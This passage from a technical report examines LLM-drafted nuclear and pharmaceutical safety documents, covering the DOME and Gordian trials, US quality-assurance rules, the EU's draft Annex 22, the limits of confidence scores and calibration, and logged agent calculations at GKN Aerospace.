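| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The newer models did better in the same test, and Claude received full marks throughout. But the Microsoft tool scored higher than ChatGPT on traceability. It named documents in the text, such as the calculation report ECAR6327, but gave no reference list. ChatGPT gave a list but did not link individual claims to it. Claude cited a document and section number for each piece of technical information. A reviewer who treated traceability as a sign of accuracy would therefore have preferred the Microsoft tool's draft, which had the wrong leak limit,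 to ChatGPT's, which had the right one.

Three drafts of one section are too few to establish how often this happens. Sinha Roy and colleagues do not say who assigned the scores, or whether the scorers knew which system had written which draft. They also do not mention repeating the comparison, and GPT-4o might have copied the leak limit correctly on another run. They attribute the Microsoft tool's low scores mainly to GPT-4o, but the tool also used its own retrieval system, which may account for some of the difference. All three models are old by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current system would perform.

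Even the draft with full marks contains an apparent inconsistency that a safety reviewer should query. Claude wrote that the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically, uses "2-out-of-4" voting, meaning that shutdown starts when any two of four channels detect a problem. The same passage then describes three channels, A, B and C. There may be a good explanation, such as a fourth channel elsewhere or a disagreement between the source documents. The evaluation quotes the passage as an example of good technical detail and does not mention the mismatch. Claude's section-level citations would at least let a reviewer settle the matter quickly.

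### What the safety analysts found

The analysts found features of other reactors in the Microsoft tool's chapter. It described emergency core cooling systems and control by boric acid, which operators of many water-cooled reactors dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. The gas-cooled design relies on neither. The chapter also gave the reactor a thermal power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what DOME can host. One analyst suspected that the tool was generalizing from larger gas-cooled reactors. The same analyst also objected to a passage about hydrogen production.

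These errors resemble the highly enriched fuel in the AGN-201M draft, but this time retrieval may not have caused them. Sinha Roy and colleagues call the borrowed features hallucinations, which suggests that GPT-4o took them from its training. Another Idaho team, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), had already seen LLMs do this in tests on licensing documents for operating reactors. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* sorts the retrieval failures into four types: the LLM received the wrong document, failed to verify the accuracy of the source text, used its own knowledge instead of the retrieved text, or made something up.

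A stored copy of the retrieved passages helps a reviewer tell whether the draft's statement about boric acid came from one of them. If a passage mentions boric acid, the reviewer can ask why the system retrieved it for this reactor. If none does, the statement has no source in the record and should come out of the draft until someone finds one.

The chapter lacked much of what the analysts wanted. It had few numerical values and no tables or figures, and one analyst wrote that it failed to set out safety classifications and system boundaries clearly. This was partly because the embedding model could not process tables or images in the source documents. Some reactor values also did not exist yet because the design was hypothetical.

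The chapter also contained leftover prompt instructions, first-person remarks and pieces of conversation between the agents. The software limited how many turns the agents could take, so it sometimes cut them off and put the unfinished exchange into the document. The tool's review agent passed the chapter on with the agents' discussion still in it. A log entry showing that the review agent had run would have been accurate, but a safety reviewer could have learned very little from it about the quality of the review.

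The analysts still estimated that starting from the draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. That is believable for a first draft, especially as the people who ran the tool were not safety specialists. The report later calls the saving "demonstrated", but nobody timed the work. The figure is a judgement about one descriptive chapter, and accident analysis is harder to write. It also does not show how long an analyst would need to find an error like the leak limit. The team had no human-written chapter for comparison, because the approved DOME analysis follows an older template.

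### What a later reviewer can reproduce

Unlike a conventional calculation tool, an LLM can produce different drafts from the same prompt, because it usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, favoring likelier pieces. Sinha Roy and colleagues call the output "not reproducible or predictable".

The content also seemed to depend on the retrieval settings. The baseline used passages of 1,200 tokens, and the team changed one setting at a time.

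| Setting | Baseline | Change | What happened to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage length | 1,200 tokens | 600 | More standards, document numbers and design details |
| | | 2,400 | Repeated the reactor building description almost word for word |
| Overlap between passages | 180 tokens | 0 | Did not reliably reach the later structures |
| Neighbouring passages added | 1 | 2 | Included placeholders for missing details |
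| Maximum passages per document | 4 | 1 | Read like a generic template |
| Minimum relevance | 80% | 20% | Added plausible features with no clear source |
| | | 100% | Lost the wind and snow loads |

The team generated three drafts for each variation in neighbouring passages but apparently only one for most other settings, so chance may explain some of these differences. The wind and snow loads could have disappeared because of the stricter threshold or by chance in that run. A reviewer cannot investigate either possibility if the record omits the settings.

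The placeholders are more useful than the DOME team's evaluation suggests. One marked the dimensions as still to be confirmed from a named calculation report. The team counted this as a loss of quality, although it serves the same purpose as the gap markers in the AGN-201M pilot.

Repeating the DOME test soon became difficult. The tool had no version number, so the team identified it by the date they copied its source code, 23 January 2026. A feature for validating the whole document, meant to help keep facts consistent between sections, was not working. The cloud provider had scheduled GPT-4o for retirement on 31 March 2026, about a month after the report came out, with GPT-5.1 as its replacement. A nuclear plant can run for decades, so questions about its safety documents may come up long after the model that drafted them has been retired.

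A later reviewer who has only the prompt and the model's name can still do several useful things:

- read what the LLM was asked to write, and see whether the prompt stated basic facts such as the reactor's power
- give the same prompt and sources to a newer model and look closely at the places where the drafts differ
- search for other documents made with the same model or prompt after someone discovers a fault in one of them

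The audit trail should record the exact prompt rather than a summary. Mapes and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 answered up to 100% of the study's questions correctly, but gave wrong answers after slight changes to the prompt. The trail should also include the model's release date or version with its name.

The reviewer cannot run the retired model, so they cannot measure how often it would have got the leak limit wrong, which takes many repeated runs. They also cannot remove a cited passage to see whether that model would still have written the same sentence. An applicant who expects to need such tests could use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, and archive it with the software and settings.

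A reviewer can make most factual checks without regenerating the draft. The leak limit, for example, can be corrected by looking up the figure of 5,500 in the design document. The stored passages would also show whether GPT-4o had received that figure, and so whether the error came from retrieval or from the writing. For a safety review, keeping the source documents and retrieved passages is more useful than being able to regenerate the draft.

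### Gordian: the right number as the wrong kind of limit

A month after the DOME report, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a trial of Gordian, an AI tool from Everstar. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis for the same hypothetical gas-cooled reactor into the form of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in about a day, a task that DOE says normally takes a team four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the result was chapter 5 of an application. The tool worked from three safety analyses that experts had already written, along with NRC documents and federal regulations. The DOME tool had to draft from design documents, which is probably harder than converting finished analyses.

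Gordian retrieves passages and writes text with citations. Experts wrote instructions for each step of the drafting, which the team calls skill modules. These include a cite-only rule, the required contents of each section and self-checking routines. An expert reviewer found the document consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first issue that later revisions will correct. DOE also praises the tool for identifying missing and inconsistent information in its sources, but neither account gives an error count.

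A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. That is hard to reconcile with DOE's announcement, which describes the output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

An operating range covers the values at which a plant normally runs. A safety limit is a value the plant must not exceed, because the barriers that contain radioactive material may fail beyond it. A setpoint for automatic reactor shutdown normally lies between the two, so that the equipment has time to act before the plant reaches the limit.

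In an invented example, a source document gives a normal range of 700 to 750 °C for the gas leaving the core, automatic shutdown at 800 °C and a safety limit of 900 °C. The draft states that the reactor normally operates at up to 900 °C, and cites the right page of the right document. A reviewer who follows the citation finds 900 °C and the words "outlet temperature". The number, unit, parameter and reactor all match, but the draft presents the safety limit as the top of the normal range. An operator who relied on the statement would think it normal to run with no safety margin.

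Such an error could easily pass the checks described so far, including the number search that would probably have caught the wrong leak limit. Retrieval can make the problem worse if it separates a number from the table heading that identifies the type of limit. A conflict scan might flag 750 °C and 900 °C as two values for the same parameter, although both are correct, and an engineer in a hurry might then change one to match the other.

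One remedy would be to store each value's limit type in its own field, next to the value and its source. Software could then check that the operating range lies below the shutdown setpoint and the setpoint below the safety limit. For a parameter that must stay above a minimum, such as coolant flow, the order would be reversed. An engineer would still have to confirm the labels, because a consistent set of wrong labels would pass the software check.

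DOE plans a reviewing agent that will compare drafts with NRC guidance, and a scoring scheme that will give Gordian's performance a confidence grade. The reviewing agent may catch missing topics, but NRC guidance does not contain this reactor's temperatures, so the agent will catch confused limits only if it also compares each statement with the design documents.

### What US quality rules require

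Commercial applicants in the United States already have to check designs and keep records, whatever tools they use. The main requirements date from 1970 and are in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The text, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, has 18 criteria for work that affects a plant's safety functions. It never mentions software, unlike the aviation rules on tool qualification, which require evidence that a software tool is reliable for a stated use.

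Criterion III, on design control, requires the applicant to verify that the design is adequate, for example through a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or a test programme. The verifiers must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they may work for the same organization. The criterion applies to accident analyses, among other things, and to the acceptance criteria for inspections and tests, such as a containment leak limit. Criterion XI requires test procedures to include the limits from the design documents, so a wrong limit in those documents can end up in the test that was supposed to protect against leaks.

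Appendix B does not specify who "performed the original design" when an LLM wrote the draft. The sensible reading is that the engineer who wrote the prompts and selected the sources is one of the draft's authors, so someone else must check it. Otherwise, an engineer could generate a calculation and then approve it as its independent checker. A second LLM is a poor choice for the independent checker because the criterion refers to individuals or groups, but it could help a human checker find errors.

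The independent verification a safety reviewer needs also takes more than a second person. A colleague who reads the draft without opening the design document would satisfy the wording about who checks, but would probably miss the leak limit. The methods listed in Criterion III are more demanding because an alternative calculation or a test can contradict the original result.

Criterion XVII of Appendix B requires enough records "to furnish evidence of activities affecting quality". These must include the results of reviews, tests and audits, and related data such as the qualifications of personnel, procedures and equipment. Inspection and test records must identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable, and any action taken on deficiencies. The word "Checked" with a name and a date provides considerably less than this. Prompts,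 model versions and retrieved passages could reasonably count as related data, but Appendix B does not list them, and keeping them would not replace the results of a review.

Under Criterion I, the applicant may delegate quality assurance work to contractors or consultants but keeps responsibility for the programme. An applicant who buys a drafting tool therefore remains responsible if the tool writes a wrong leak limit. Under Criterion VI, authorized personnel must approve documents for release, and changes must also be reviewed. If a new model regenerates a section of an approved report, the applicant should treat the new text as a change, even if the prompt and sources are the same.

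The NRC may soon offer an alternative to these rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a proposed rule from July that would add a streamlined appendix on quality assurance. The appendix would grade the requirements and, where appropriate, end NRC oversight of suppliers. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance timetable from the same month (2026) gives 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. If NRC oversight of suppliers shrinks, the applicant's own checks on an AI vendor will matter more.

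### What nuclear regulators say about AI

The NRC says it evaluates how applicants and plant owners use AI within activities it already oversees, and does not regulate AI as a standalone technology. In October 2024 it published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It concluded that the existing framework was generally sufficient, but that some areas might need clearer guidance. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was considering a central guide that would also serve licence applicants. The NRC does not appear to have issued such a guide, or any position on AI-drafted applications. Applicants therefore have the general rules in Appendix B, but no list of the AI records they should keep.

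The Gordian team would like to change this. In April 2026, Nuclear News reported that it was pursuing a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. This was a plan by the developers and their partners, not an NRC commitment. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* names the NRC as a collaborator in the trial, but DOE's announcement does not. Even if the NRC did collaborate, a demonstration with a hypothetical reactor is not regulatory acceptance.

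Guidance would be useful soon, because the kind of conversion Gordian performed is likely to become more common. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that makes it easier for commercial applicants to rely on earlier DOE authorizations of the same reactor design. An AI tool could help with the paperwork, but it could also copy an error from the DOE document into the application and cite that document accurately.

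The NRC also uses AI, and Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that it is shortening the agency's reviews. An NRC official quoted by FedScoop says that experts always validate the outputs. This human check is particularly important if the applicant and the regulator use similar LLMs. Both models may have learned from the same texts about water-cooled reactors, so the regulator's model could fail to flag an incorrect mention of boric acid in the applicant's AI-generated draft.

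Critics want the NRC to go much further. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes in licensing more likely, and that operators must themselves show that they control a plant's risks. The DOME chapter supports the worry about mistakes, but it does not show that AI increases them overall, because neither trial measured how many errors human authors make in a first draft or how many human and AI errors survive review. Comparing those numbers would provide much better evidence for or against a ban than the time savings DOE has publicized.

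The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has worked on AI throughout 2026, but mostly on uses other than drafting safety documents. In May, it published the findings of a seven-month project with industry on AI that classifies images and video for monitoring and inspection. It concluded that the UK's rules, which specify outcomes more than methods, are well suited to AI. The findings are not a formal regulatory position and do not cover LLMs used for such drafting.

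*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the consultancy Adelard, says the nuclear industry needs agreed principles for uses of AI that include generating evidence for safety cases. It recommends breaking each principle down into claims and working out what evidence would support them. It also asks whether an LLM's written chain of thought explains a decision or only makes it more traceable. The report is advice to ONR, not ONR policy, and Adelard thinks the nuclear industry is at an early stage with AI.

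Adelard also separates AI failures that people or monitoring software can easily detect from those that are "plausible but wrong", and rates the second kind as riskier when they affect safety functions. It developed the scheme for plant control systems, but the distinction fits the DOME draft well. Any analyst who knows the facility would notice a thermal power of 600 megawatts in a building designed for 20. A leak limit of 10,500 looks as reasonable as 5,500, so a reviewer with limited time should start by checking values like that against the design documents.

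## Confidence scores and the EU's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing

The US nuclear quality rules require records of reviews, tests and approvals but do not mention confidence scores, whereas the EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in drug manufacturing, does. The annex would become part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards a factory must meet so that its medicines are safe and of consistent quality. The European Commission opened a consultation on the draft in July 2025. According to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates.

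### What the draft requires

The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example would be a model that examines photographs of filled vials and accepts or rejects each one.

Under clause 9.1 of the draft, manufacturers should, where applicable, have the system record a confidence score with every result when they test an AI model. The clause does not cover daily production, so an inspector investigating a rejected vial cannot count on finding its score. Under clause 9.2, the model should have a threshold so that it makes predictions "only when suitable". If a score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" instead.

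The draft sets no value for the threshold. It also does not require the scores to be calibrated, so a model that is right 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence could satisfy both clauses. The draft's testing requirements offer stronger protection because they directly measure how often the model is right. Before testing starts, an expert in the process must set acceptance criteria, such as the share of defective vials the model must catch, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. This requires the factory to know how well its human inspectors perform, and *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that most organizations have never measured this.

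Under the EU's draft rules, LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", because the draft requires a model to give identical outputs for identical inputs, which LLMs often fail to do. This requirement is a poor test of safety. A supplier can make an LLM's answers much more repeatable by setting it to always choose the most likely next piece of text, but the LLM will then repeat its mistakes too. Drapeau points out that drug makers already control many variable processes, including people's work, and that LLMs are harder to control for other reasons, such as training data that nobody outside the supplier can inspect.

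The draft permits LLMs in non-critical work, provided that qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) complained in its comments that the draft does not explain what a "direct impact" is, which leaves the boundary between critical and non-critical work unclear. For example, a wrong specification can affect the product, even though drafting one may look like paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration has already sent a warning letter over AI-generated specifications.

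### Still a draft in late 2026

ISPE asked the drafters to allow LLMs in critical applications where a manufacturer has evaluated them rigorously and justified the risk. In its notes from a February meeting with industry, EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected the final document by the end of the year.

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, has since said in an interview that the drafters would decide whether the text could focus less on whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic and more on its impact on patients and products (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to gather evidence on safeguards for generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts, including how reliably such safeguards can detect made-up data, what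 should happen when they detect uncertainty, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

None of this has led to a new published text. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final version, which the Commission must then publish. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the annex as a work in progress. The drafters may therefore still soften the proposed exclusion of LLMs, and manufacturers cannot yet cite any version of Annex 22 as a rule in force.

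### Five numbers called confidence

The draft does not define "confidence score". In a model that sorts vials, the score is usually the probability the model assigns to the category it chose. In an LLM system, at least five different numbers are called confidence scores, and the 0.97 in the pressure vessel record could be any of them.

| Score | How the software obtains it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
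| Token probability | Reads the probabilities the LLM gave to the pieces of text it wrote | How expected the wording is, given the text before it |
| Stated percentage | Asks the LLM for a number | The LLM's self-report |
| Agreement | Generates several answers and counts how many match | How stable the answer is |
| Retrieval similarity | Compares the embeddings of the query and a passage | How close their topics are |
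| Second model's rating | Asks another LLM to grade the answer | How good the answer looks to that LLM |

Token probability has the firmest mathematical basis. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. If an LLM writes "7.31" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, the product is 0.96. But in the vessel example, the calculation tool had just returned 7.31, and the LLM only had to copy it. The high probability shows that the LLM was unlikely to write a different number at that point, not whether the workshop will radiograph the seam. A low probability can be equally misleading, because when an LLM could phrase an answer in many ways, the probability is split among them.

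The confidence score an LLM gives depends heavily on its instructions. Accenture publishes documentation for a tool in which an LLM scores software tests from 0 to 1 by how certain it is that they test a security property. The LLM must answer "not relevant" rather than give a score below 0.5. A score of 0.0 means it is confident the test is irrelevant, so a reviewer who took 0.0 to mean "no idea" would misread the record. In practice the scores cluster at 1.0, about 0.7 and 0.0, so raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 would change very little.

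Comparing repeated attempts can expose mistakes that vary between them, such as a misread digit, but not an assumption they all share, such as full radiography in the vessel example. Retrieval similarity is calculated before the LLM writes the answer, so it cannot rate that answer. The AGN-201M pilot applied its 0.30 threshold to a related number, the similarity between a finished sentence and a passage. A second model's rating can be more informative if that model is given the right evidence.

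Different scores also help with different questions among the five a reviewer has to ask. A score from a second model that compares a sentence with its cited passage helps the reviewer judge whether the passage supports the sentence. No score establishes that a source applies to this design, and only a score tested against correct answers helps show whether the claim is true. The record should therefore name the method beside each number. Robovision's *View confidence score for predictions*, a help page for image-recognition software, has only one kind of score to explain but still warns that a high score "does not necessarily mean the prediction is correct".

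### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s, a share s of the outputs with that score is right:

P(right | score = s) = s

To measure how far a system departs from this, an engineer collects outputs whose correct answers are known and sorts them into bins by score, such as 0.9 to 1.0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

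ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of outputs, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of them that are right and conf_b their average score. Suppose a system scores 600 design values at 0.95, of which 540 (90%) are right, and 400 at 0.70, of which 300 (75%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The formula treats overconfidence in the first bin the same as underconfidence in the second, although overconfidence is much worse in a safety review.

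A low ECE does not make a score useful. Consider two systems that produce the same 1,000 values, 950 of them right:

| | Scores | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 values at 0.95 | 950 | 0 |
| System B | 900 values at 0.99 | 891 | 0 |
| | 100 values at 0.59 | 59 | |

Both are perfectly calibrated. With system B, a reviewer who checks the 100 low-scoring values will find 41 of the 50 errors. With system A, a reviewer who checks 100 values will find about five, because every value has the same score and the reviewer can only choose at random.

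The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average of (confidence score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. System A's Brier score is 0.048 and system B's is 0.033. ISPE lists the measure among those it thinks suit generative models better than the draft's classification metrics. It would be a sensible addition to the draft, though people would still have to establish which outputs are right.

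### What a score of 95% leaves open

Suppose system A produces a design with 1,000 values. About 50 of them are wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong values will usually be between 36 and 64, and a component that uses 20 of the values has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of having all of them right.

Engineering errors often have a shared cause, however. Now suppose the 1,000 values come from 20 standards, 50 values from each. Each standard in the document store has a 5% chance of being a superseded edition, and if it is, all 50 values taken from it are wrong. Over many projects, 5% of values are still wrong, so the score of 95% is still perfectly calibrated. For any single project the picture is very different:

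| Wrong values in the project | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 or more | 26% |

With independent errors, 100 wrong values would be almost impossible.

Shared causes are especially dangerous where a design relies on two protections. A pressure vessel, for example, has a wall thick enough for the design pressure and a relief valve that stops the pressure from rising too far above it. If the values for the wall and the valve each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 case out of 400. If the errors instead share a cause, such as a superseded standard used for both values, both are wrong in 1 case out of 20, even though the confidence scores are the same.

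The provenance record helps much more than the confidence score here. A reviewer can compare the 20 editions in the record with a list of current ones in a few minutes and, if one is out of date, find every value that came from it. Checking the edition is better than testing one value from each standard, because a new edition usually keeps many of the old values and the reviewer might pick one that hasn't changed.

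In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that a European drug maker used to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures, by risk. Quality staff approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared the results by site, it found that the tool had never rated a deviation at one packaging site above medium, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, so it looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a lower rating when they were missing.

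This account comes from one consultant and includes no error counts, but the mechanism is believable. A calibration test on the combined results from all sites could have missed the problem if only a few came from the packaging site. The draft's rules on test data fit the case better than its rules on confidence. They call for manufacturers to divide the inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by geographical site, and to have enough test data for each. They also require regular checks that the inputs still match the model's intended use. The company chose a similar remedy. Staff now need a formal change and an assessment before they use the tool at a site it was not trained on.

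### How well LLMs know when they are wrong

Token probabilities can be well calibrated on simple tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice questions before the training that turned it into an assistant, and 0.074 after it, so that training made the model's probabilities less trustworthy. Multiple-choice questions also have only a few possible answers, so their probabilities are much easier to interpret than those of a paragraph in a safety report.

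Stated percentages did much worse on difficult technical questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected 2,500 questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and other fields. They asked each LLM for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They then measured calibration error with a variant of the ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root.

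| Model | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73% |

GPT-4o, the model behind the DOME draft, typically gave confidence scores of about 90% for answers that were nearly all wrong. The test exaggerates the problem, because the organizers kept only questions that leading LLMs of the time had failed. The models tested are also old, and newer ones answer far more of these questions correctly. But the result is still a fair warning that an LLM may give equally high confidence scores on unusual and routine engineering problems, even though it is right much less often on the unusual ones.

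Another experiment concerns abstention, which the draft's "undecided" result would require. In a post on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model's share of right answers was two percentage points lower than the older model's, but it gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers. Drapeau objects that an "undecided" flag works only if the system can reliably detect when it lacks the answer, and doubts that LLMs can. OpenAI's result shows that this ability can be useful even when it is unreliable. But more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong, which supports some of Drapeau's caution. SimpleQA is a hard test and the models answered from memory,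 so the error rates do not apply to a system that retrieves design documents. A manufacturer would have to repeat the measurement on its own documents and questions.

### Multiplying partial scores

Since no single number captures every source of doubt, some engineers want to combine several. One approach gives an answer separate scores for how well the LLM's training covers the subject, how close the question is to cases in that training, and how stable the answer is when someone rephrases the question. The overall confidence is the product of the three scores, so three scores of 0.95 give about 0.86.

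If the three scores were probabilities that three necessary conditions hold, the correct formula would be:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the separate scores is the same thing only if the conditions are independent, and here they almost certainly are not. An LLM with little training data on a subject is also likely to be far from any familiar case and to change its answer when the wording changes, so the method counts much the same weakness three times.

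How much this matters depends on the scores. With three scores of 0.95, the true joint probability must lie between 0.85 and 0.95, however the conditions depend on each other. The product, 0.86, is close to the lowest possible value, so the error is modest. With scores of 0.95, 0.25 and 0.50, the product is 0.12, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. The product can also be too high if the conditions tend to fail in different cases.

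A more basic objection is that the partial scores are not probabilities of this kind. An LLM can answer correctly about a subject that its training barely covered, for instance because retrieval supplied the right page. Nobody has shown that "some variation between answers" deserves 0.75 and not 0.60. The product also falls as designers add factors, so five scores of 0.95 give 0.77 even if the answer is the same. Multiplying also hides which score is low. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 give about the same product as three scores of 0.77, but a reviewer who saw the first three separately would know which one to investigate.

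Other fields keep different kinds of uncertainty separate. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) uses two frameworks for what it calls "different but related aspects of uncertainty", one of which is a standard set of words for probabilities. An engineering record could likewise list the partial scores separately. A team that wants one number can still multiply them, provided that it uses the result only for ranking. To turn the combined scores into probabilities, the team would have to compare them with the outcomes for several hundred checked values and adjust them to match.

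### When a score helps a reviewer

The best use of confidence scores in a safety review is to rank which values to check first. Reviewers don't have time to check everything with equal care, and system B above shows how much they can gain if wrong values tend to have lower scores. This tendency matters more than calibration, because a system whose scores were all ten points too high would still put the same values at the top of the reviewer's list.

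Abstention also requires someone to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on how often the system is wrong above it. In system B, a threshold of 0.9 sends 100 values to a person and accepts 900, of which nine are wrong. Nine errors might be tolerable in a list of spare parts but not in a reactor's shutdown settings, so the engineer should check every one of those settings whatever its score. It makes more sense to sort a review list by the chance of error multiplied by the harm it could do than by confidence alone, which would put a doubtful paint code above a containment leak limit with a score of 0.99.

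A confidence threshold also has to be tested on the same kind of work it will be used for, with the same types of document and question and enough cases in each subgroup. If an engineer checks 50 values from one subgroup and finds no errors, the result supports an accuracy of at least about 94%, at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence. Supporting 99.9% takes about 3,000 values without an error. Few engineering teams have that many checked examples, so there is usually little evidence that a threshold achieves such accuracy.

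Confidence scores can also lose their calibration when the system changes. The draft annex requires manufacturers to document any change to a tested model or its surrounding system and to decide whether to retest. Drapeau notes that the supplier of a hosted LLM can change the model or its hidden instructions whenever it chooses, and that a manufacturer cannot act on a change it does not see. One way to detect such changes is to run a fixed set of questions with known answers every week and compare the scores and error rates with those from the original test.

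Finally, reviewers should check a random sample of the values that the system accepted. Otherwise they see only its low-scoring outputs and cannot tell whether the high-scoring ones have become less accurate. The sample should include values from every source document and every site, because a small subgroup can be entirely wrong without much effect on the average. In the packaging case, the quality team looked at every classification but found the fault only after comparing the sites.

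## Logged calculations: an agent processing jet engine loads at GKN Aerospace

When software calculates a number, a reviewer can have an execution log, which is better than a confidence score. At the Swedish engine division of GKN Aerospace, *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an agent that produces such logs. The agent prepared the loads for a strength analysis of a turbine rear structure, a large frame at the back of a jet engine. The team posted the paper in March 2026, and a revised version appeared in the *Journal of Mechanical Design* in July. The two versions describe the evidence differently, which affects how much weight the result deserves.

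### How the study divides the work

A conventional script needs input in a fixed form and stops or goes wrong when a supplier changes that form. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use an LLM, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to adapt to such changes. It reads the company's written procedure, inspects the new files and writes a script that calls a conventional loads tool. The tool converts units, selects the most severe load cases and writes input files for ANSYS, a commercial program that calculates stresses. The engineer reviews the plan and the results and remains responsible for them.

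The aim is to keep engineering calculations in tools that someone has already verified. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes a similar split, in which a structure's failure probability comes only from running solver code, never directly from an LLM. But an LLM agent writes that code, and at GKN the LLM writes the script that connects the tools. The split therefore shows that a program computed the number, but that program could still be wrong.

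The word "verified" also needs care. The loads tool is a small Python package called ductile-loads. Its download page describes it as certified under a Design Quality Management System but also as a sample tool, and its documentation calls it a demo package. A reviewer who finds a "certified" tool in a log should ask for its exact version and that version's test records.

### What goes into the log

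Pradas-Gómez and colleagues set out 12 requirements for such a system, several of which concern records. Together they call for a log with these contents:

| Logged item | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Messages, prompt, and model and tool versions | Seeing what the engineer asked for and which system did the work |
| Arguments of each tool call | Seeing the values and settings that went into the tool |
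| Outputs and error messages | Finding failed attempts and warnings |
| Checksums of files | Confirming that nobody has changed them since the run |
| Timestamps | Putting the steps in order |
| Generated code, stored beside the inputs and outputs | Reading the method and running it again |

The checksums work like the content hashes in the AGN-201M pilot. The log is meant to support the usual sequence, where one engineer does the work, another checks it and a third approves it. The first engineer can watch the tool calls as they happen and stop the agent if it goes wrong. The checker can read the script and test it. The approver can compare checksums to confirm that the files awaiting approval are the ones the checker examined.

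A checker who has the saved script, the input files and the right version of the tool can also repeat the calculation without the LLM. Unlike regenerating the DOME draft, this check does not depend on the model staying available. Repeating the calculation would repeat any mistake in the script, so the checker still has to read it.

### Four changes in the input

The engine manufacturer had sent new loads because the design of a neighbouring component had changed. The geometry and the analysis methods stayed the same, but the delivery differed from the previous one in four ways.

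| Change | Effect if the script ignores it |
|---|---|
| YAML file instead of JSON (both are text formats for data) | The tool cannot read the file |
| Imperial units instead of metric | Silent error |
| Load points named right and left instead of port and starboard | The stress analysis fails |
| Instruction to multiply all forces in the x direction (Fx) by 1.04 | Silent error |

In a silent error, the software finishes normally but returns wrong numbers. The unit error is silent because an ANSYS load file contains no units. ductile-loads' *Input/Output Formats* shows that a force in that file is a bare number such as 1.000e+02, and the engineer has to keep the units consistent. The tool's imperial unit of force is the klbs, or thousand pounds, which equals 4,448.22 newtons. If the script skips the conversion, ANSYS treats a force of 10 klbs as 10 newtons. An experienced engineer would probably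 notice stresses thousands of times too low, but the software would give no warning.

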